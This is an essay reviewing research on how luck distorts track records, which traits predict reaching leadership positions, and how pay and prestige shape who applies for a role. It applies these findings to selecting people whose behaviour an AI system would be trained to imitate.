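People seem to imitate the lucky. In *Imitation and Luck*, Theo Offerman and Andrew Schotter (2009) studied what people do when they can see others' choices and earnings in tasks where chance affects the outcome. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, imitation played an important part in participants' choices even though it was not the best strategy, and it could lead them to take more risk.

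One of the tasks was a takeover game. The usual version works like Akerlof's car market. A company is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to a buyer, who makes a single bid. A bid of 60 buys nothing 40% of the time, loses money 40% of the time and makes a profit 20% of the time. It loses 9 on average, so bidding nothing would be better. But if ten people play separately and all bid 60, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them makes a profit, possibly as much as 30. Someone looking for the most successful bidder will find one who bid high and got lucky.

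Apesteguia and colleagues tested imitation in a setting modelled on copy-trading platforms, which let investors automatically copy another investor's trades. Participants first chose among lotteries, which measured their attitude to risk. They then picked one of four assets and decided when to sell it, within a limit of 40 periods. The assets differed in how much their prices moved, and two of them could crash. The researchers told participants about all the assets' features and gave them a simulator for trying them, so ignorance of the assets is unlikely to explain the results.

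Participants then faced the same investment problem again. One group simply repeated it. Another first saw a list of the first group's earlier choices and profits, with the highest earners at the top. A third group saw the list and could also choose someone on it to copy. Copiers received whatever that person earned in the second round, not the profits on the list, and they didn't know what the person would do. Similarly, a developer who picks a template on past results accepts whatever the template would do next.

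In the third group, 35% of participants copied somebody, and the vast majority chose a person who had held the riskiest asset. Those who didn't copy anyone also chose riskier assets than the group that saw no list, and so did participants who saw the list but couldn't copy. The most risk-averse people were the most likely to copy. Participants took more risk than they had earlier shown they preferred.

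By contrast, Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele (2016), whose work Apesteguia and colleagues discuss, found that seeing other traders' portfolios made people choose less risky ones, possibly because the information drew attention to outcomes that could have happened but didn't. If so, showing a developer how a candidate's decisions might have turned out could be as useful as showing how they did turn out.

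Data from real platforms are also mixed. Liu and colleagues (2014), cited by Apesteguia and colleagues, found that copied trades were more likely to make money than ordinary trades, but that the losing ones typically lost more. We would expect this if copiers favour people with frequent small gains and occasional large losses. Copying is also heavily concentrated. On eToro, one of the largest platforms, the top 5% of copied traders accounted for 92.8% of copying relationships in May 2018, so if one of them was merely lucky, many people were copying that luck.

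### When results reveal skill

Track records are more informative when they contain many independent trials. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms, each with high or low skill and some amount of luck. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. In one version, each firm draws its luck once, from a very heavy-tailed distribution, and keeps it for life. The share of highly skilled firms rises at first, then falls back towards its initial 50%. As in the earlier windfall example, the firms that last longest are mostly lucky rather than skilled.

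When firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even though luck was just as heavy-tailed. Firms then had to do well repeatedly to survive, and skill helped each time. The number of independent trials matters for people too. An investor who bought one stock at the right moment and held it for twenty years has twenty years of excellent results, but they may all come from a single good guess. Fifty property deals during one boom may also amount to little more than one trial, because the same rising market lifted all of them.

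It can take many trials to tell a better manager from a riskier one. Suppose a steady manager averages 0.5 a year, with a standard deviation of 1, and a worse but riskier manager averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The worse manager comes out ahead 39% of the time in a single year. His average is higher 19% of the time over ten independent years, and 8% of the time over 25. Few people stay in one job that long, so a developer would need records of many separate decisions within each year.

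Results from a single period can be noisy. In the stores that Huffman and colleagues studied, managers in the top fifth one quarter had a 43% probability of being there again the next. That is about twice what chance alone would give, but more than half of them still fell out of the top fifth. Several quarters were more informative than one, and the best of the prediction models that the researchers compared used eight past quarters. Managers who had done well in previous stores also tended to do well after moving to a new one, which is some evidence of skill, since the store had changed.

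More trials don't remove the advantage of taking risks when everyone is equally good. If the ten managers in the earlier example competed on their average over 100 rounds, the risk taker would still win 18% of the time, because averaging would reduce everyone's variation by the same factor. But the ten averages would be very close together, so a developer who looked at the gaps as well as the ranking could see that the managers were about equally good.

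Developers should therefore compare people who took similar risks. Loan officers whose bank assigns applications at random are a good case because they face similar borrowers and a similar chance of bad luck. When people choose their own risks, an observer can try to adjust for the differences. Some copy-trading platforms, for example, give each investor a risk score based on factors such as borrowing, volatility and diversification.

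Such adjustments work poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a trader's strategy makes steady profits but has a 2% chance each year of wiping out the fund. He has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a loss, and his results will look good and safe for most of that time. An observer would need almost 150 years of results to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster. The only practical way to discover the risk is to examine how he makes his money.

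Track records are more reliable evidence of skill in jobs with many comparable decisions and quick feedback, such as lending, routine medical diagnosis or weather forecasting, so these jobs are better sources of people for an AI to imitate. Company founders and heads of government make few comparable decisions, choose many of their own risks and often benefit for years from one early success. Their records are therefore among the least reliable evidence of skill, although a developer looking for proven success might notice these people first.

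## What is known about the traits of people who reach the top

The tournament models predict that contests favour overconfident people and risk takers. In the popular view, people at the top are also ruthless, vain and hungry for power. If this view is accurate, an AI that imitates successful people will copy those traits too. Psychologists and economists have tested much of this view, though they have studied some traits far better than others.

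### Becoming a leader and leading well

Psychologists distinguish leader emergence from leader effectiveness. Emergence is how much others see someone as a leader, usually when they know little about that person's performance. Effectiveness is how well a leader guides a group towards its goals. For example, a talkative stranger who ends up chairing a meeting has emerged as a leader, whether or not the meeting achieves its goals.

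A trait may help people emerge as leaders without making them more effective, or the reverse. If it only helps them emerge, a developer who picks leaders gets more of the trait but no extra competence. Measures of emergence also vary a lot, from ratings after an hour's discussion among students to rank in a company many years into a career. Only company rank comes close to what people mean by reaching the top.

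### Ambition and assertiveness

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, followed American students into their careers. Their first study covered 457 people who had completed a personality questionnaire between 1999 and 2008, as undergraduates or MBA students at three universities. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, these people reported their influence at work, control over subordinates and rank, which the researchers combined into one measure of power. The second study did the same with 214 other graduates and added ratings from 540 of their coworkers.

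Extraversion, which covers sociability, energy and assertiveness, predicted power in both studies. In the first, students who were one standard deviation more extraverted later had about 0.25 standard deviations more power (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.34). The figure in the second was 0.24. Power can't have caused the difference, since the students had not yet started their careers. If we treat 0.25 as a correlation and apply the earlier formula, the most powerful 1% would average 0.67 standard deviations above normal in extraversion.

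The coworkers' ratings suggest why extraverts rise. In the second study, power correlated with building alliances and using influence (0.49), doing the job well (0.45), caring about others (0.36) and intimidating people (0.21). Extraverts did more of all four, but intimidation accounted for only a small part of their advantage.

Many sociable people don't want to run anything, so extraversion isn't the same as ambition. Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller studied ambition more directly in *On the Value of Aiming High* (2012), which used data on 717 high-ability Americans followed for seven decades. The more ambitious ones got more education, more prestigious occupations and higher incomes. But these don't necessarily bring power. Anderson and colleagues point out that a lawyer may have a prestigious, well-paid job but little power in her own firm.

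For people nearer the top, the richest data come from ghSMART, a consulting firm that assesses candidates for executive jobs. Its interviewers question each candidate for four hours about their life and career, then grade about thirty characteristics. Kaplan and Sorensen (2017), in *Are CEOs Different?*, analysed 2,603 of these assessments, using factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores. Four factors account for about half the variation:

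- general ability, which raises every grade
- execution (being aggressive, fast and proactive) versus interpersonal skill (respect, listening and teamwork)
- charisma versus analytical skill
- strategic focus versus attention to managerial detail

Candidates for CEO scored modestly higher than the average candidate on general ability, execution, charisma and strategic focus, by about 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations. The same four qualities also predicted who later became a CEO. Of 1,768 people whom ghSMART had assessed for other jobs, 184 went on to become CEOs. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on execution were 16.5% more likely to do so, a rise from about 10% to about 12%, and charisma had a slightly smaller effect. Assertiveness therefore seems to help both early in a career and close to the top.

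### Overconfidence

The theory of how overconfident people win promotion is much better developed than the evidence for it. A good test would measure overconfidence in junior managers and then track who was promoted, but most studies start with people who are already executives. Kaplan and Sorensen cite a survey by Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), which found CEOs more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than chief financial officers. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, classified CEOs as overconfident if they kept options on their own company's shares when a rational investor would have cashed them in to spread the risk. Neither method can show whether these CEOs were overconfident before they were promoted or became so after things went well.

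Research assistants who read the ghSMART reports judged 64% of CEO candidates and 49% of candidates for chief financial officer to be risk takers. Among outsiders competing for a CEO post, the apparent risk takers were more likely to get it, even after Kaplan and Sorensen controlled for the four factors. People assessed for other jobs were also somewhat more likely to become CEOs later if they had been judged risk takers.

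This fits the prediction that contests favour risk taking. It doesn't establish overconfidence, because a person can know the odds and still take the risk. The assistants also had no definition of a risk taker, and may have partly judged how bold a career looked in hindsight.

### Taste for control

*Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management*, by David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982), comes closest to linking a desire for power with promotion. New managers at the telephone company AT&T had written stories about ambiguous pictures. Coders scored these stories for need for power (a wish to influence or impress others), need for affiliation (a wish for warm relationships) and self-restraint, measured by how often the word "not" appeared.

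Among managers in non-technical jobs, those who combined a moderate or high need for power with a low need for affiliation and a lot of self-restraint tended to have reached higher levels 8 and 16 years later. The pattern didn't predict success among managers with engineering responsibilities. The need to achieve, which is closer to wanting to do a thing well, predicted promotion only at lower levels, where a manager's own work counts for more.

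This is decent evidence, since the stories came before the promotions. But it comes from one company several decades ago, and because it concerns a combination of motives, it can't show the effect of need for power alone. Need for power also differs from a taste for control, since someone may want influence only for what they could do with it.

Economists have isolated the desire for control in laboratory experiments. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening gave one player in each pair the right to choose between projects, along with the option of giving that right to the other player. Many players kept the right even when giving it up would have earned them more money.

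In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) estimated what control is worth to people. Each participant stated the minimum effort she would require from her partner to hand over the decision. At that level she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up, and each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. The researchers then offered her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to make. If she cared only about money, she would value them equally. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that matched giving up control, by about 17% on average. A typical participant would therefore give up control of a gamble worth £100 only in return for one worth about £117.

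A taste for control therefore seems to be common, so a developer would probably find some of it in anyone she copied. Neither experiment shows that people with more of it get promoted, because the researchers didn't follow anyone's career. Huffman and colleagues did study real store managers, who paid to choose a puzzle themselves, but didn't track their promotions either. The popular belief that people at the top love control for its own sake may be right, but it is based mostly on the AT&T stories and guesswork.

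### Callousness

Anderson and colleagues designed their studies mainly to test whether disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, helps people gain power. People's scores on a disagreeableness questionnaire had almost no relation to their power 14 years later. The coefficient was 0.045 in the first study (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.02 in the second (−0.12 to 0.15).

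The researchers looked hard for exceptions, but moderately disagreeable people did no better than the very agreeable or very disagreeable. The result was much the same for men and women, in large and small organisations, and in workplaces that participants described as harsh and selfish as well as in kinder ones.

The second study offers an explanation. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. In the study's model, intimidation adds 0.11 to the effect of disagreeableness on power and the lack of generosity subtracts 0.16, so they nearly cancel. If this explanation is right, people who are both aggressive and generous should have more power, and extraverts did tend to be both.

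Even with almost no relation overall, the most powerful people could still be more disagreeable than average. If the true correlation were 0.14, the top of the first study's interval, the most powerful 1% would average 0.37 standard deviations above the mean in disagreeableness. About 5% of them would be more than two standard deviations above it, compared with 2.3% of everyone. The best estimate, 0.045, implies a shift of only 0.12. The graduates were also about 38 on average, and most were probably nowhere near the top.

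Research on psychopathy, roughly a mixture of callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, shows a similar pattern for more extreme traits. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) pooled 92 independent samples in a meta-analysis, *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, and found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with leading well. The small advantage in becoming a leader seems to belong to men, while psychopathic tendencies counted against women. Boldness may help while callousness hurts, much as aggression and lack of generosity had opposite effects among the graduates.

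Boards don't seem to prefer unpleasant executives. Among the people whom ghSMART assessed for a CEO post, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the interpersonal side were 17.9% more likely to get the job. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012), an earlier study of 316 CEO candidates, found that companies later did better under CEOs with more general ability and stronger execution skills. Kaplan and Sorensen conclude in the 2021 version of their paper that boards give interpersonal skills too much weight. If so, the final choice favours likeable people over slightly more effective ones.

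Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024), in *Have CEOs Changed?*, extended the data to 4,939 assessments at 1,394 companies, and their results make this conclusion less secure. From 2009 onwards, the CEO candidates whom companies hired scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on interpersonal skill than those they rejected, whereas before 2009 there was no difference. The effect for CEOs was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the type of company and whether the candidate already worked there, although it remained clear for more junior executives. The larger sample also includes many of the assessments from the smaller one, so it isn't an independent check.

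Kaplan and Sorensen find that people on the execution side rise further, where execution mostly means moving fast and holding others to account. They report weaker evidence for the cynics' view. People whom the research assistants rated as nice were less likely to become CEOs later, but that estimate isn't statistically significant. The "nice" rating went to 77% of CEO candidates and 78% of all candidates.

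### Narcissism

Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, want admiration and tend to exploit other people. For this trait, the difference between becoming a leader and leading well matters most. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) pooled 54 samples on ordinary, non-clinical narcissism. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.16 with becoming a leader (18 samples, 3,131 people) and 0.03 with effectiveness as a leader (32 samples, 5,593 people). The second figure is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the samples used personality tests, but six of the 32 on effectiveness inferred narcissism from public information, such as how prominently a CEO's photograph appeared in the annual report. The correlation is still 0.03 without those six.

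First impressions probably explain much of the gap. Narcissists often dress well, talk confidently and make people laugh. In a study by Delroy Paulhus that Grijalva and colleagues describe, groups without an appointed leader met over several weeks. Members found the narcissists confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but hostile, arrogant and cold by the end. Across the pooled studies, the correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that the correlations differ.

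Extraversion can account for narcissists' whole advantage in emerging as leaders. Narcissism correlates at 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates at 0.33 with leader emergence. If narcissists emerged as leaders only because they were extraverted, narcissism and emergence would correlate at 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18. The actual correlation is 0.16, so narcissism gives no advantage among equally extraverted people.

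A developer who wants an assertive leader as a template could therefore compare candidates who are about equally outgoing and pick the least narcissistic, and she should lose little by doing so. However, Grijalva and colleagues report that leaders are most effective at a moderate level of narcissism, so the very lowest scorers may not be ideal.

The emergence figure may be a poor guide to careers, because 12 of the 18 samples were undergraduates and many of the studies had strangers take part in a group discussion. The figure for the six samples of working adults was 0.12. Hogan Assessment Systems, which publishes one of the narcissism tests and employed one of the researchers, supplied 18 of the effectiveness samples. Its test had a correlation of 0.06 with effectiveness, while the most widely used test had a correlation of −0.09. Both correlations are small, but the average of 0.03 depends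 partly on which test researchers used.

Narcissism correlated at 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own leadership, but at only 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings and 0.02 with their peers'. Narcissists' higher self-ratings are therefore mostly overconfidence, and a developer who asked leaders how good they were would be especially likely to pick narcissists.

### General ability

People who reach the top tend to be capable. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the careers of more than a million Swedish men to the tests they took at 18 for military service. The tests included a measure of cognitive ability and an interview in which a psychologist scored qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

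Among Swedish men, CEOs of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors and scored about half a standard deviation higher in an interview with a psychologist. Larger companies also had more talented CEOs. But the median large-company CEO was only in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% when cognitive ability, interview score and height are combined. Many thousands of men with better scores never ran a large company.

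This design avoids two common problems. The tests covered nearly every young man in the country, including those who later failed, and the men took them long before they had any power. But the army wasn't trying to measure honesty or narcissism, so the data can't show whether future CEOs already differed in those traits.

In the ghSMART studies, CEO candidates with more general ability were more likely to be hired. Kaplan and Sorensen found that one standard deviation more ability raised the likelihood of being hired by 24.8%. In the larger sample, Decressin and colleagues found a gain of about six percentage points, nearly all of it from 2009 onwards. The general ability factor may partly reflect how impressed the interviewer was, since an interviewer who likes a candidate may raise every grade. Still, it also predicted who became a CEO elsewhere, where ghSMART had no part in the hiring.

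By contrast, university grades didn't predict power among the 317 graduates for whom Anderson and colleagues had data. The coefficient was −0.10, with an interval that just includes zero. These graduates had all got into selective universities, so range restriction may have weakened the correlation. The Swedish results are more useful to a developer because they show that choosing leaders brings in people of above-average ability, though a good ability test would select for ability much more strongly.

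### Integrity

Integrity may be both the trait that matters most for a template and the one about which these studies provide the least information. ghSMART's interviewers graded integrity, which their guidelines describe as earning trust and not cutting corners ethically. Kaplan and Sorensen converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 4, on which A and A+ both count as 4 and A− as 3. Integrity averaged 3.88, the highest of all the characteristics. CEO candidates averaged 3.86, slightly below the 3.89 for chief financial officer candidates.

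Any grade below an A is at least a full point lower, so an average of 3.88 means that at least 87% of candidates got an A. The more likely explanation seems to be that a long conversation about a person's own career seldom reveals dishonesty, especially since a dishonest candidate is the one describing it. But nearly all senior executives may be scrupulous.

It is not known whether integrity helped candidates get hired. In the 2017 version of the paper, Kaplan and Sorensen tested hiring against the four factors and the research assistants' impressions, but not against integrity itself. The factors are a poor substitute because they account for only about 18% of the variation in integrity grades. Integrity correlates at 0.29 with general ability, 0.31 with interpersonal skill, and negligibly with the other two factors, and the squares of these correlations add up to 0.18. Boards could therefore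 have valued integrity highly or ignored it without much effect on the published results. Decressin and colleagues' follow-up omits integrity from its tables of individual traits.

### Self-reports, survivors and the effects of power

Much of this evidence relies on what people say about themselves, which seems to be only a minor problem for measuring power. In the second study by Anderson and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own power in their department correlated at 0.67 with their coworkers' ratings and were no higher on average, although the participants had picked those coworkers themselves. Leaving out the self-ratings did not change the main findings.

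Self-reports of callousness are more doubtful. Correcting for random errors in the questionnaires would raise the first study's coefficient only from 0.045 to about 0.06, but deliberate deception could hide a larger effect. If the most manipulative students described themselves as kind, and their skill at deceiving people later helped them to rise, the studies would have missed the people a developer should fear. The students had little reason to lie, since they filled in the questionnaire for extra course credit, but practised liars might have lied anyway.

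The samples are also missing some people. About a third of the people Anderson and colleagues contacted for the first study replied. As students, they had been no different in personality from those who didn't reply. But the researchers excluded anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees, so we can learn little from the study about people who start companies. The ghSMART sample contains only people who held a senior job or whom a company was already considering for one. Ruthless managers who had been caught, or whose colleagues had refused to work with them, would mostly have dropped out by then.

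A shortlist can also create a false trade-off through Berkson's effect. If managers can reach it by being either forceful or good with people, the forceful candidates will look less pleasant than the others on the list, even if the two traits are unrelated among managers in general. This may explain some of the contrast between execution and interpersonal skill, so the contrast doesn't show that a developer has to accept a harsh template to get an effective one.

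Finally, power may change people. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some bosses were no worse than anyone else on the way up, but behave badly because of their position. That would explain why so many people have met a nasty boss even though nastiness doesn't help anyone become one. The study's data offer limited support for this explanation. If power had made these graduates much nastier, the powerful ones should have been more disagreeable when the researchers measured personality again in 2018, but disagreeableness still had no relation to power. Middle managers may not have enough power for it to change them that way.

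The possibility that power corrupts people matters more for imitation than for ordinary hiring. A faithful copy would react to power as the original person would. If power would corrupt a kind person, it would also corrupt their copies, even if the person was recorded before gaining power.

### How much of the popular picture holds

| Trait | Main evidence | Link with reaching the top | Link with leading well |
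|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Anderson and colleagues: 457 and 214 graduates, followed for about 14 years | About 0.25 for extraversion | Positive for execution skills |
| Overconfidence | Surveys and share options of serving CEOs | Plausible, but not measured before promotion | Unclear |
| Taste for control | McClelland and Boyatzis: AT&T managers, followed for 16 years | Positive for need for power combined with self-restraint, in non-technical jobs | Not tested |
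| Callousness | Anderson and colleagues; Landay and colleagues: 92 samples | Zero to weakly positive | Weakly negative |
| Narcissism | Grijalva and colleagues: 54 samples | 0.16, explained by extraversion | 0.03 |
| General ability | Adams and colleagues: over a million Swedish men | Positive; the median large-company CEO is in the top 17% | Positive |
| Integrity | Kaplan and Sorensen: 2,603 assessments | Not tested | Not tested |

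People at the top are unusually assertive, as is popularly believed, and they probably take more risks. The evidence is against the popular claim that they are unusually callous, at least for careers inside American organisations. They are slightly vainer than other people, which seems to go with being extraverted. The popular claims that they are overconfident and love control could still be true, since nobody has tested them properly.

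The result on callousness should reassure a developer only a little. If disagreeable people rise as often as agreeable ones, a group of successful people will contain about as many disagreeable people as a random group of the same size.

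## How pay and prestige change who applies

Even a developer who knew which successful people to copy would need their agreement. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, because each person decides whether the offer is worth taking. Economists call this self-selection. The developer can choose only among people who come forward, and the pay, fame and influence on offer affect who does.

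### A rule for who applies

In a simple model, a person applies if

w + v > o

Here w is the pay, v is the private value she puts on everything else the role offers, and o is her outside option, meaning the value of her best alternative plus the trouble of applying. The private value might come from interesting work, status, helping people or having power over them.

Someone who could earn £90,000 elsewhere will apply for a role that pays £100,000 even if she has no interest in it. Someone who could earn £200,000 will apply only if she values the role itself at more than £100,000. Able people usually have better alternatives, so an able applicant probably has a strong reason besides the pay for wanting the role, such as a desire to help people or to control them.

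Adding influence to a role attracts people with a taste for control. Suppose the value of people's outside options has a standard deviation of £20,000, and the value they place on the influence in a low-influence role has a standard deviation of £5,000. Both are normally distributed and independent of each other. If 5% of people apply, the applicants' average taste for control is 0.5 standard deviations above the population's. If the role gains enough influence to raise the £5,000 to £20,000, and the developer adjusts the pay so that 5% still apply, that average rises to 1.46 standard deviations above the population's.

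Higher pay dilutes this effect because it brings in people who don't care about influence. If it raises the share who apply from 5% to 20%, the average falls from 1.46 to 0.99. But everyone who wanted the influence still applies, so the developer has to tell them apart from the rest. The rule also doesn't account for differences in how much people care about money, and higher pay attracts those who care about it most.

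### Who wants to work for the government

Two similar experiments, in India and Denmark, tested whether dishonest students want government jobs, and they reached opposite results.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) had 669 final-year students in Bangalore each roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. Higher numbers earned more money, up to 126 rupees (about $2.80) in total. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about 34% reported totals that only around one honest person in a hundred would reach. Students with above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want one.

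To check whether the dice game predicts real corruption, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize. Researchers had already made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over about two years. Nurses with above-median dice totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent from work while drawing their pay. This is good evidence that the game predicts real dishonesty, at least petty fraud against an employer. A second game, in which students could lie at another student's expense, didn't predict who wanted a government job.

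Hanna and Wang also asked whether choosing the ablest applicants would make corruption worse. In their account, the government pays everyone the same, but private employers pay able people more. An able student therefore gives up more by joining the government, and will do so only if she expects a lot from the job besides the salary, such as the satisfaction of public service or the proceeds of corruption. An exam that picks the ablest applicants might then also pick unusually corrupt ones.

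However, Indian applicants may spend years preparing for the civil service exams, and able people presumably need less preparation. If one step up in ability raises private pay by £5,000 but also saves £5,000 worth of preparation, the two effects cancel out, and able applicants need no stronger motive to apply than less able ones.

The data fit this second case better. Cheating was unrelated to ability and predicted a preference for government jobs about equally well among more and less able students. Hanna and Wang conclude that screening by ability would neither worsen nor reduce corruption. Their sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference, since even the overall gap of 6.3 points was significant only at the 10% level. But a developer should probably not expect a skill test to remove dishonest applicants.

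In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found that honest students were the ones who preferred public service. They studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, who played 40 rounds of an online game. In each round, a student thought of a number, saw the result of a die roll and then reported which number she had thought of. A correct guess earned her 2 kroner (about 33 cents). An honest person should guess correctly about seven times in 40, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

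cheat rate = 6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)

A student who reports 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the others. Among the 155 students who had graduated and started work by the end of 2017, the difference between those in public service and the rest was about the same, though with so few people it could have been chance.

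Money explains part of the Danish result. Students who considered pay especially important cheated more and were 20 percentage points less likely to want a public career, which in Denmark usually means lower pay. Generous students cheated less and were more likely to want a public career. Controlling for these two differences reduces the gap in cheating by 30%.

Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at various pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner (about $3,300) a month more, those who still chose the public job cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. When the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more, those who chose it were less honest than those who didn't. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that raising public pay would attract more dishonest candidates in Denmark.

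### Career prospects in Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ambitious recruits care less about helping others. In 2010, when the Zambian government was hiring health workers for remote villages, the researchers randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. In one group, the recruitment posters read "Want to serve your community?" In the other, they read "gain skills and boost your career!" and listed the better jobs recruits could move into later.

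The career posters attracted better-qualified people, with an average exam score of 24.8 instead of 23.3. More aimed for a higher-ranking post (25% versus 19%). They were also less prosocial on average, meaning that fewer expected to stay in the community and identified closely with it. This difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. There was no difference among the applicants ranked highest for skill.

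The researchers explain this with the same logic as Hanna and Wang. A very able person has better alternatives than a village health post, so if she applies anyway, she probably cares a lot about the village. Better career prospects also attract less able people who care less, but they won't get the job if the selectors pick the ablest applicants, as the local panels in Zambia mostly did.

All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied. When they arrived, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities as a benefit of the job. After the training, the two groups gave similar answers.

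The career recruits were better at the job. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the questionnaires because it is based on what the recruits achieved. It doesn't show that the career recruits were as honest as the others, since the researchers didn't measure honesty.

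### Advertised pay in Uganda

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give health advice and sell medicines and household goods. Existing promoters earned widely varying amounts, so BRAC could advertise the same job with different earnings figures. Some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others up to 30,000, and others that they would earn at least 7,000.

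Deserranno found that higher advertised pay attracted 36% more applicants but discouraged some of the people BRAC most wanted, women who had already volunteered in health care, from applying. According to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, about 40% of women in the comparison group thought that the job put earning money ahead of social goals such as community health. Advertising the highest pay raised this share by about seven percentage points. The women knew little about the job, so they took the pay as a clue to what it was like.

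Promoters recruited with the lowest figure also carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years, those recruited with the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Character may explain only part of this difference. Ashraf and colleagues cite Deserranno's finding that promoters who earned less than they had expected were 14 points more likely to leave. A woman who had read "up to 200,000" could easily have expected more than she earned.

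### Why the results differ

Dishonest people probably prefer jobs where they can profit from dishonesty. An Indian official may have many chances to take bribes, while a Danish official has few, and a Dane who mainly wants money can earn more in finance. Public employees in many poorer countries also earn more than they would in the private sector, so high pay and opportunities for corruption may attract the same people. Barfort and colleagues could test only the effect of pay, because they had no way to vary how corrupt their students thought the government was.

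The difference between Zambia and Uganda probably comes from what each advertisement suggested about the job. Recruits in both groups of Zambian districts named service to the community as the main benefit, so the career posters seem to have added a reason to apply without making the job look selfish. In Uganda, high pay made a job that combined care and selling look more like selling. Zambian panels also had more choice. They interviewed almost five applicants for each post and could pick the most able, while BRAC had only two or three for each vacancy.

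Ashraf and colleagues cite an experiment by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi in which higher salaries for Mexican civil servants attracted better-qualified applicants who were just as prosocial. The research slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* report that changes to recruitment made little difference, but monitoring and financial incentives had an effect. Pay and career prospects can change who applies, but the direction of the change depends on the job and on people's alternatives.

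### Recruiting people for an AI to imitate

The Zambian result is the most useful for demonstrators, who supply examples of particular tasks. A developer who can check their work mainly wants skill, and good career prospects should attract skilled people. If the developer can't check the work, honesty matters too, because an expert who is supposed to spend an hour on each example could spend five minutes and claim to have spent the hour. People in the dice games also report something nobody can verify, so the Danish result is a reason to worry about attracting demonstrators with high pay alone.

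Templates are harder to recruit well, because the developer copies all of their conduct. The Indian result suggests making it hard for them to profit from their copies. A developer could refuse to give templates a share of the copies' earnings, keep their names secret and allow them no contact with the copies. These terms would put off people who want money, fame or favours. They can't put off everyone who wants influence, because the copies will still make decisions as the template would, perhaps in thousands of offices, and some people will apply mainly for that reason.

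Low pay might even make this worse. In Denmark, it seems to discourage people who mainly want money, leaving those who want to serve. But a badly paid role with enormous influence should appeal both to people who want to serve and to those who want power. None of the four studies measured how much people wanted control, so they can't show which group would be larger.

The wording of the offer may matter more than it does for ordinary jobs. Pay affected how Ugandan women saw the promoter job because the job was new to them, and being someone an AI imitates would be new to everyone. An advertisement offering the chance to "shape the decisions of the future" would probably attract different people from one asking for help recording how careful people work, even if the terms were identical.

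All of this goes well beyond the evidence. A health worker in a Zambian village has little power, and what a student does for 33 cents may not predict what she would do in charge of a ministry. The Indian study and most of the Danish one also measured which jobs students said they wanted, and some of those students will end up in other jobs. The studies are stronger evidence that the terms of an offer can change who accepts it than that any particular terms would attract good people for an AI to imitate.

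### Nomination and invitation

A developer can also weaken self-selection by asking people to nominate their colleagues. It may then hear about capable people who would never have applied. Nominators have often known a candidate for years, which gives them time to see past a good first impression.

Although the Zambian panels chose among applicants, they show what local people look for. Three of the five members of each panel came from the neighbourhood health committee. Being among the top three applicants for skill raised a candidate's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, aiming for a higher-ranking job by 6 to 11, and being among the three most prosocial by 3 to 7. Knowing the village leader or the health centre's staff made little difference, so the panels don't seem to have favoured their friends. But they may have rewarded ambition more than concern for the village, and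 people who nominate templates could do the same. Ambitious people can also ask friends to nominate them.

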